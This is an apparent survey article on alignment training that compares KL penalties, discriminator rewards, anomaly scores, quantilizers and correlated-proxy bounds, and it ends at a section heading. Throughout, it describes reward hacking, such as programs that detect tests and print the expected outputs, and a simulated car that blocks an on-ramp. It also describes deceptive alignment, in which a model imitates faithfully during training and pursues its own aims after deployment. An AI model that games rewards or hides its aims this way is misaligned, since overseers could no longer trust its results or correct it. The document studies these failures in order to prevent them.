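# Rewarding typical behavior versus rewarding good behavior in AI alignment training

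## Three ways to score behavior by resemblance

Many methods for training AI systems score a system's behavior by how closely it resembles previously collected behavior. The reference may be text that people wrote, actions that an expert took, or the same model's outputs from an earlier stage of training. Developers use these scores to make output read naturally, to preserve a model's existing abilities while it learns a new task, and to stop it from exploiting mistakes in how they grade it.

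Resemblance is not the same as quality, though. Ordinary human code contains bugs, and the best solution to a problem may be one that nobody has written down. Researchers therefore disagree about what these scores are useful for. Some treat closeness to familiar behavior as a safeguard. Others think it is the wrong target, or doubt that it protects against much. Still others give it a minor role, counting it only after an answer has passed a correctness check.

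The *reference distribution* is the behavior that new behavior is compared against. *Typicality* is how closely the new behavior resembles it under a given score. Three scores matter most here: a reward from a classifier trained to distinguish new output from reference data, a penalty for diverging from an earlier model, and an anomaly score that rises as a behavior becomes less probable.

### Policies, rewards and exploits

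A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning treats this assignment as a *policy*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the complete response. Training samples responses from the policy, gives each a number called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable.

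The *true reward* measures what designers want from a response. They can seldom compute it, so they train on a measurable stand-in, the *proxy reward*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a function that checks the result itself, for instance with unit tests or an answer key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that this is partly an attempt to prevent the model being trained from gaming a learned score. In the version that *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses for mathematics, a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

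Either kind of proxy can diverge from the true reward. Lambert describes a familiar pattern in RLHF, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses peaks and then declines. One cause is *reward hacking*, where the model produces *exploits*, which are behaviors that earn a high proxy reward but a low true reward. For example, a model may learn to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

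Verifiers also have gaps. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace each digit of a number according to a fixed rule, but it could copy a hint instead. The verifier checked only the last pair of the answer, so correct solutions and copied hints earned the same reward.

### Four answers to one prompt

To compare the three scores, suppose a user asks for a short program, unit tests serve as the verifier, and only four programs are possible.

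- **A** is the ordinary correct program, the one most programmers would write.
- **B** is an ordinary wrong program with a common bug.
- **C** is a novel correct program, which solves the problem by a method that hardly anyone uses.
- **D** is an exploit, which detects the tests and prints the outputs they expect.

The comparison also needs a *reference policy*, a model that represents the reference distribution and that developers can sample from. This is usually the model before reinforcement learning. Here it gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.498, and C and D 0.001 each. The tests give A, C and D a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The true reward is 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and D.

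Without a resemblance score, the proxy reward doesn't determine which policy training produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that when a verifier gives only 0 or 1, infinitely many policies reach the maximum and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. For example, a policy that always prints the expected outputs has an average reward of 1, and so does a policy that always writes the ordinary correct program.

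### The discriminator reward

A *discriminator* is a classifier that estimates the probability that a response came from the reference data rather than the policy. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a method for training a generator to produce data that such a classifier labels as real. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) used this method to train policies. As a policy's behavior becomes harder to distinguish from an expert's, the policy moves toward the situations the expert reaches and the actions the expert takes in them.

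In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) use the discriminator's probability as part of a language model's reward because tests leave out much of what people value. For example, a patch that rewrites an entire function may pass every test and still be of little use to a programmer who asked for a small fix. They retrain the discriminator alongside the policy, so the score changes as the policy does.

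The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Write $\rho(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ in the reference data and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the current policy. If the classifier sees equal numbers of samples from each, its training objective at $y$ is

$$\rho(y)\log D(y) + \pi(y)\log\bigl(1-D(y)\bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $\rho(y)/D(y) = \pi(y)/(1-D(y))$, and hence

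$$D(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) interprets this as a local density ratio, because the odds $D/(1-D)$ equal $\rho/\pi$. A response scores 1/2 if the policy produces it exactly as often as it appears in the reference data, and less if the policy produces it more often than that.

An ideal discriminator therefore doesn't penalize rarity by itself. Suppose $\rho$ is the reference policy's distribution. At the start of training the policy matches it, so all four programs score 1/2, including the exploit, D. If training then raises D to 10% of responses, the retrained discriminator gives it 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. C would get the same score if it became that common. The discriminator penalizes programs that the policy produces more often than the reference policy does, whether they are exploits or discoveries.

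A policy that maximizes this reward alone matches the reference distribution. Damani and colleagues show that rewarding the policy with $D$ itself amounts to minimizing a divergence between the policy's distribution and the reference distribution, which is positive whenever the two differ. In the example, such a policy would still write the common bug 49.8% of the time.

### The KL penalty

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

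$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The unit is the *nat* when natural logarithms are used. A KL penalty subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the average reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include this penalty. Practice in RLVR is less settled, and Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

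The formula above is the *reverse* KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses and heavily penalizes frequent responses that the reference almost never gives. The *forward* KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's responses and penalizes the policy for abandoning them. People often summarize reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this intuition does not reliably hold when the divergence is a penalty on a reward. Coverage then depends mostly on the size of $\beta$ and on how reward differences compare with the reference probabilities. From here on, "KL penalty" means reverse KL.

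The complete objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward. Its best solution follows in three steps. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and dividing by the total:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

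Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\bigl(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)+\beta\log Z$. Then substitute this into $J$. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum occurs only at $\pi=\pi^*$.

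Language-model researchers often take this derivation from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and judges that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The forward penalty has a different optimum, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives as $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

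With $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 1 multiplies a program's reference probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, before the division by $Z$. B gets no reward, and its probability falls almost to zero. A ends near 99.6%, and C and D near 0.2% each. Equal rewards leave the ratios between the three passing programs' probabilities unchanged, so these programs divide B's share in proportion to what they had before. As a result, the novel program and the exploit both double in probability.

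Now suppose that a fault in the grading code gives the exploit a reward of 2. The table shows where the policy ends up.

| Program | Reference policy | Exploit earns 1, β = 0.1 | Exploit earns 2, β = 0.1 | Exploit earns 2, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary correct | 50.0% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 86.8% |
| B, ordinary wrong | 49.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 11.7% |
| C, novel correct | 0.1% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
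| D, exploit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 1.3% |

The exploit, D, dominates the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ but makes up only 1.3% of its outputs at $\beta=0.5$. Comparing two extreme policies shows why. Always writing D has a KL divergence of $-\log 0.001$, or 6.9 nats, while always writing A has one of only 0.69 nats, because the reference writes A half the time. The penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, D scores 1.31 (a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.69), and A scores 0.93 (1 minus 0.07). At $\beta=0.5$, the penalty on D rises to 3.45, which exceeds its reward, while A still scores 0.65. The two programs are equally common in the optimal policy when $\beta$ is about 0.16.

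The heavier penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference where the reference is wrong, so the common bug (row B) returns in nearly 12% of responses. The share of truly correct programs (A and C together) is 50.1% under the reference policy, 2.2% at $\beta=0.1$ with the faulty grader, and 87% at $\beta=0.5$. It peaks at about 92% when $\beta$ is near 0.32. A designer who sees only the proxy reward can't find that peak, because the average proxy reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls.

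With the faulty grader, the heavier penalty raises C from under 0.01% to about 0.2%, but the novel program remains rare. D is more common than C at both values of $\beta$ because the grader gives it a higher reward.

Real training only approximates this optimum. Developers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from samples. The simplest estimate is the log ratio $\log\bigl(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr)$ for each response that the policy produces. Shah and colleagues found that the effect of this estimate depends heavily on where it enters the training code. Subtracting it from the reward pushes the model in the correct direction on average. If it is added directly to the training loss instead, its gradient averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. They fine-tuned two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, with the estimate in the loss at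 values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, and training became unstable at several of those values. Training was stable in their experiments with another estimator, which popular algorithms place in the loss, but its gradient is biased. Two teams that both report a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ may therefore be optimizing different objectives.

### The anomaly score

A density-based anomaly score is the simplest of the three. Developers fit a model $p$ to reference data and score each new item by

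$$s(y)=-\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is a probability for discrete items such as text and a probability density for continuous measurements. The less probable the item, the higher the score. For long texts it is common to average over tokens. The detector in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), for example, is a language model fine-tuned on activity logs of harmless users in a simulated organization, and its score for one user's day is the mean of $-\log p$ over the tokens it has to predict.

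Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes the usual rule, which counts a point as normal if its density exceeds some level, chosen for instance so that the normal region holds 95% of the probability. The paper shows that this rule can fail even when the model of the data is exact. With the reference policy as $p$, A scores 0.693 nats and B 0.697, while C and D score 6.9 each. A 95% threshold therefore passes both the correct program and the common bug, and flags both the discovery and the exploit.

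A policy's average anomaly score and its KL divergence from the reference reward different policies. The average score equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, so a policy can lower its average by moving closer to the reference or merely by becoming more repetitive. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which scores the choices of AI agents by their probability under a model of human behavior, notes that an agent that always makes the most common human choice can score as more human-like than one that varies as people do. The four programs show the same effect. The reference policy's own responses have an average anomaly score of 0.708 nats. A policy that writes A every time has an average of 0.693, so by this measure it is more typical than the reference policy, although its KL divergence from the reference is 0.69 nats, compared with zero for the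 reference policy.

What a high improbability score means depends on why someone computed it. In a search for insider threats, a day of improbable activity is a reason to look more closely at an employee, though *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* cautions that a high score does not necessarily mean malicious intent. In particle physics, Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events*, fit a density model to 61 measured features of particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and score each collision by $-\log p(x)$. They pick out the least probable collisions as possible leads to new physics, without claiming a discovery. A training penalty would instead treat a high score as a fault.

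Both readings apply to the four programs. C and D have the same anomaly score of 6.9 nats. An ideal discriminator also gives them the same reward whenever the policy produces them equally often, and a KL term penalizes them at the same rate. All three scores depend only on probabilities, and the reference policy assigns both programs the same probability. Yet the designers want the novel program to become common and the exploit to disappear. When does a preference for the familiar suppress new, correct behavior, and when does it stop the policy from exploiting a flawed reward? What information beyond a reference probability could distinguish the two cases?

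## The case for staying close to trusted behavior

Designers choose a proxy reward because it tracks the true reward on behavior they have seen or can easily imagine. Suppose a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the designers want shorter commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained cars on this proxy in a simulator. In one result, a car stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so average speed rose. But the commutes of the drivers stuck behind the stopped car grew without limit.

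Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so their driving gave little evidence that speed and short commutes go together in that case. The core argument for resemblance as a safeguard is that a high proxy score is evidence of a good result only where the proxy and the true reward go together, and designers usually have grounds to believe this only for familiar behavior. Optimization makes the problem worse, because a search for the highest score tends to find behavior whose score is too high. Keeping the policy near behavior on which they trust the proxy helps designers guard against exploits they can't list in advance.

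The case for staying close to trusted behavior holds even if unfamiliar behavior isn't bad on average, as long as nobody knows how bad it could be and the worst cases would outweigh the improvements missed by avoiding it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), derived a guarantee from this reasoning. Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by proxy reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests using human actions as the trusted distribution, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

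A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ ranks the possible actions from highest to lowest proxy reward and takes actions from the top until they make up 10% of the trusted distribution's probability. It then samples from those actions in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

The guarantee concerns harm that the proxy misses. Let $h(y)\ge 0$ be the hidden harm of action $y$, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be its trusted probability, and let $Q(y)$ be its probability under the quantilizer. The selected actions have a total trusted probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by $q$ and gives every other action zero. Hence $Q(y)\le \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q$ for every action, and

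$$\sum_y Q(y)\,h(y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,h(y).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If one in a million trusted actions causes a disaster, at most one in ten thousand actions from a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ will cause one. The proof doesn't require knowing what the harm is or where the proxy goes wrong.

The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains why a quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under a given guaranteed limit on expected harm. If a policy makes some action $t$ times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action, and expected harm would then be $t$ times as high. A policy that always picks the best-scoring action has a very large $t$, and if the trusted distribution never contains that action, there is no bound. A quantilizer keeps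 $t$ to at most $1/q$ for every action and makes the best-scoring actions as probable as that limit allows.

The four programs from the previous section show how a quantilizer differs from a KL penalty. With the faulty grader, which gives the exploit D twice the reward of A and C, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ writes D 1% of the time, ten times its reference probability of 0.1%. It writes the ordinary correct program, A, 98.8% of the time and the novel correct program, C, 0.2% of the time (if ties are split in proportion to trusted probability). So 99% of its programs are correct, compared with about 92% for the best possible KL weight. The quantilizer would write D no more than 1% of the time however large the grader's error was. If the fault gave D a reward of 100, the KL-penalized policy with $\beta=0.5$ would write D almost every time.

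The same limit applies to C. At $q=0.1$, the novel program can't make up more than 1% of the output, even if a better grader gave it the highest score.

The guarantee also assumes that the part of the true reward the proxy misses is purely harmful. *when to use quantilization* considers the case where that part can also be a benefit of unlimited size. A quantilizer's possible loss then becomes unlimited too, because the hidden benefits might lie among the low-scoring actions it discards. Only exact imitation ($q=1$) keeps a guarantee in that case. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution and do badly in repeated games. Repeated decisions are a concern partly because the limits multiply. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions in a row at $q=0.1$ can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as probable as it was under the trusted distribution.

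### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Taylor's bound holds even for a useless proxy. Designers usually know more than that, since they chose a proxy that seemed about right. Laidlaw and colleagues formalize this knowledge. They call a proxy *correlated* if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Outside those situations, the two rewards may differ by any amount. A learned reward model that accurately predicts the true reward on the reference policy's outputs meets this definition, and so does a hand-written rule such as average speed.

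The definition depends on how often a policy reaches each situation, which its *occupancy measure* records. For a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and an action $a$, this is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\bigl(p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\bigr).$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to one. The policy's average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times occupancy. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of prompts and responses.

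Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average true reward of a policy and $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ for its average proxy reward. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and $c$ their correlation. The theorem states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

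The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can measure directly. The right side is the improvement in proxy reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The charge uses the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

To prove the theorem, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The difference $\tilde Z-cZ$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, its mean is 0 and its variance is $1+c^2-2c\cdot c=1-c^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy shifts the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The average of $\tilde Z-cZ$ under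 the new policy is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\chi^2}$, and solving for the average of $Z$ gives the theorem.

The result suggests training to maximize the average proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the proxy's correlation $c$ with the true reward increases, and it reaches zero when the correlation is perfect.

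In the example with the faulty grader, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.992 under the reference policy, because that policy rarely uses the exploit. The table applies the theorem to three policies that each write the same program every time. The reference policy's true reward is 0.501.

| Policy | Proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Lower bound on change in true reward | Actual change |
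|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, ordinary correct | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| Always C, novel correct | 1 | 6.9 | 999 | −1.51 | +0.50 |
| Always D, exploit | 2 | 6.9 | 999 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The bound guarantees that always writing A is an improvement. It does not guarantee this for D, although D has twice the proxy reward, and here the caution is justified. It also does not guarantee it for C, which is just as good as A. A correlation measured on the reference policy's behavior contains almost no information about a program that the policy writes once in a thousand attempts.

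The table also shows why chi-squared penalizes rare behavior more than KL does. KL averages the *logarithm* of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If a policy always gives a response that the reference gives once in a million times, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats and its chi-squared divergence is about a million, or 1,000 after the square root. A large enough error in the proxy can outweigh a penalty that grows only with the logarithm, as happened with the KL-penalized policy at $\beta=0.1$.

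### Why the actions alone may not be enough

Penalties in RLHF usually compare the policy's action distribution with the reference policy's in each state the policy reaches. An occupancy penalty also accounts for how likely the reference policy is to reach that state.

Small changes in a policy's actions can accumulate into a large change in its occupancy measure. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that rewards saving money on insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so each action looks nearly normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift shows up in the occupancy measure because the reference policy rarely lets a patient get into that condition.

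They also prove that the weakness is general. For any penalty in a broad family on action distributions, including KL and chi-squared, and any way of scaling it, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalized objective but worse on the true reward.

In ordinary chatbot training, where the model gets one prompt and gives one response, the two kinds of penalty are equal. The same holds for KL if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained language models over several turns of conversation or with tools, because the next state would then depend on more than the model's own words.

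### Five tests

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, each with a flawed proxy and a separate true reward.

- **Traffic:** The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is a short average commute. The reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown levels in a simulated population. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The reference policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic.
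- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin and the true reward measures risk to health. The reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.
- **RLHF:** A language model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on the scores of a small reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
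- **Tomatoes:** A robot in a grid world waters plants. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better in every row, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
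|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up performing worse than the reference policy, often much worse. Any of the penalties prevented this collapse when given a suitable weight. This is the strongest evidence in the experiments that staying close to the reference policy works as a safeguard.

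Penalties on actions improved on the reference policy less reliably than the occupancy penalty did. In the glucose environment, the KL and chi-squared action penalties both did slightly worse than the reference policy. In the pandemic environment, the KL penalty scored −12.20, which is too close to the reference policy's −12.26 to count as a gain given a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs, and the chi-squared penalty scored −12.29. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference policy in both environments, and for glucose it achieved most of the gain that came from training on the true reward.

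The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less consistent. The best result in the pandemic environment, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state occupancy, ignoring actions. In RLHF, chi-squared's main advantage was reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues tried nine weights for each penalty, and the median run beat the reference model at five weights with chi-squared and two with KL. When another language model compared responses from the trained and reference models, the trained model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every chi-squared run, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to about 54%.

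Two features of the tests make the method look more effective than it would be in practice. Each figure comes from the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer relying on a proxy could not measure. The tomato robot's reference policy was also unusually good, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on the true reward and then made it act randomly only 10% of the time.

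The pandemic row shows the drawback of caution. Training on the true reward reached −2.65, and every policy that stayed close to the governments' strategies scored far lower.

### A certificate without a promise

If the lower bound for a policy is above zero, that policy is better than the reference policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy can be found. Copying the reference policy exactly gives a bound of zero, so maximizing the bound at least won't produce a worse policy. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where the bound never rises above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards using only actions that the reference policy already takes. In another environment they construct, maximizing the bound yields the best possible policy, so how much this method helps depends on the task.

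Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee by training against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. With both rewards rescaled as in the proof above, and $g$ for the policy's average rescaled proxy reward, their lower bound on the improvement is

$$c\,g-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-g^2}.$$

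This raises the certified improvement for the policy that always writes A from 0.44 to 0.48, compared with an actual improvement of 0.50. The bound for the policy that always writes C remains far below zero.

Neither version offers protection in situations the reference policy never visits. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad and the only safe course is to avoid those situations. In practice, avoiding them depends on a classifier, called a discriminator. Nobody can compute the occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of occupancies from the discriminator's output. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated the discriminator too little, and that the resulting policies still visited situations the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced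 such visits. In the pandemic and glucose environments it flagged none, though Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones.

Another weak point is that the correlation is with a reward nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues report that there is no principled way to choose the correlation's value, so they tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A designer who assumes too high a value gets a certificate that is weaker than it appears.

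### Imitating people and nothing more

A more cautious option is to drop the proxy and train the system only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this option for very capable systems in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. The better a system becomes at imitation, the less likely it is to do this, whereas greater capability makes it easier for a system to find ways to exploit a flawed proxy reward.

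The main objection is that a system might imitate people well only during training. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it *deceptive alignment*. In the case of imitation, training might produce a network containing a goal-directed part with its own aims. This part would understand that training modifies it when it imitates badly, so it would copy people faithfully until deployment and then pursue its aims. Such a network would be indistinguishable from an honest imitator on the training data.

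Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that the goal-directed part would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its current outputs affect what it can do later. But imitation training rewards accurate predictions of human actions, and beliefs about anything after the current prediction don't make that prediction more accurate. The second is that training should gradually remove the goal-directed part or put its parameters to better use. To pass for an imitator, the network must contain some component that works out what a person would do. During training, the goal-directed part only approves that component's answer, and a constant approval signal would work equally well.

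These replies make the scenario less likely without ruling it out. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument about wearing away is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built. The objection also applies to resemblance scores in general, because a score computed on training prompts measures behavior only on those prompts.

Their conclusion covers only systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, by contrast, a serious danger. The conclusion doesn't automatically extend to an agent that pursues a reward under a KL penalty, and Cohen and other colleagues argued in 2025 that such a penalty can fail to keep the agent safe. Pure imitation also limits what a system can achieve. *when to use quantilization* notes that imitating human reasoning can produce a machine that thinks faster than people but not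 one that thinks better.

### Where resemblance is part of the goal

Resembling trusted behavior is a way to avoid harm. In some tasks, it is also part of what makes behavior good, because other people have to understand the behavior and respond to it.

A clear example from 2022 involves the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of Europe, writing their moves in secret and then revealing them together. Only one can win outright, but players rarely succeed without help, since one player's units can support another's attack or defense. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

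Programs have mastered chess and Go through self-play, which means training by playing against themselves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can lead to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. There is no such assurance when a game involves cooperation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare the problem to language in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Programs that learned to communicate by talking only to each other would almost certainly not speak English, so they would be poor partners for someone who does.

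The remedy was a KL penalty toward a policy trained to imitate human players. At each turn, the program searches for moves that maximize expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in language-model training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had tested this kind of search without further reinforcement learning. At $\lambda=0.1$, the search predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored much higher. At $\lambda=0.001$, it was stronger and more human-like than search with no penalty.

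Bakhtin and colleagues added reinforcement learning and entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. The table shows selected results among the 43 players, human and program, who played at least five games. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%.

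| Participant | Use of human data | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | penalty toward human play, heavier in training | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | penalty toward human play, lighter in training | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | trained to beat the imitation policy | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | none, self-play only | 32 | 13% |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors are three or four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or that the tournament alone shows it is stronger than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

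Starting from human play was not enough to get this result. Another program began with the imitation policy and then trained by self-play without a penalty. Its play drifted from human conventions during training, and it averaged 15% in a mixed field of programs where Diplodocus-Low averaged 29%.

A later, similar case in language-model training is the discriminator reward of Damani and colleagues, which is meant to capture what people value in an answer beyond whether it passes the tests.

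Even in Diplomacy, the successful agent did more than copy human players. During its search, Diplodocus assumed that the players in the game follow human habits to varying degrees, with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves with $\lambda$ at 0.0001, the lowest value in that range. Predicting human play accurately mattered more than imitating it. DORA had already reached superhuman strength without any human data in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with.

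## The case that resemblance is the wrong target

The safety argument for imitation is that a perfect copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do, but most AI systems can't copy a person perfectly. They may be better than people at some parts of a task and worse at others, so rewarding resemblance pushes them toward the closest match they can manage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Against mimicry*, a blog post on Arbital, that the closest match can be a bad way to do the task. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation grows stronger as imitators improve, so it doesn't resolve this objection for systems that imitate imperfectly.

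### A robot that can't stack blocks quickly

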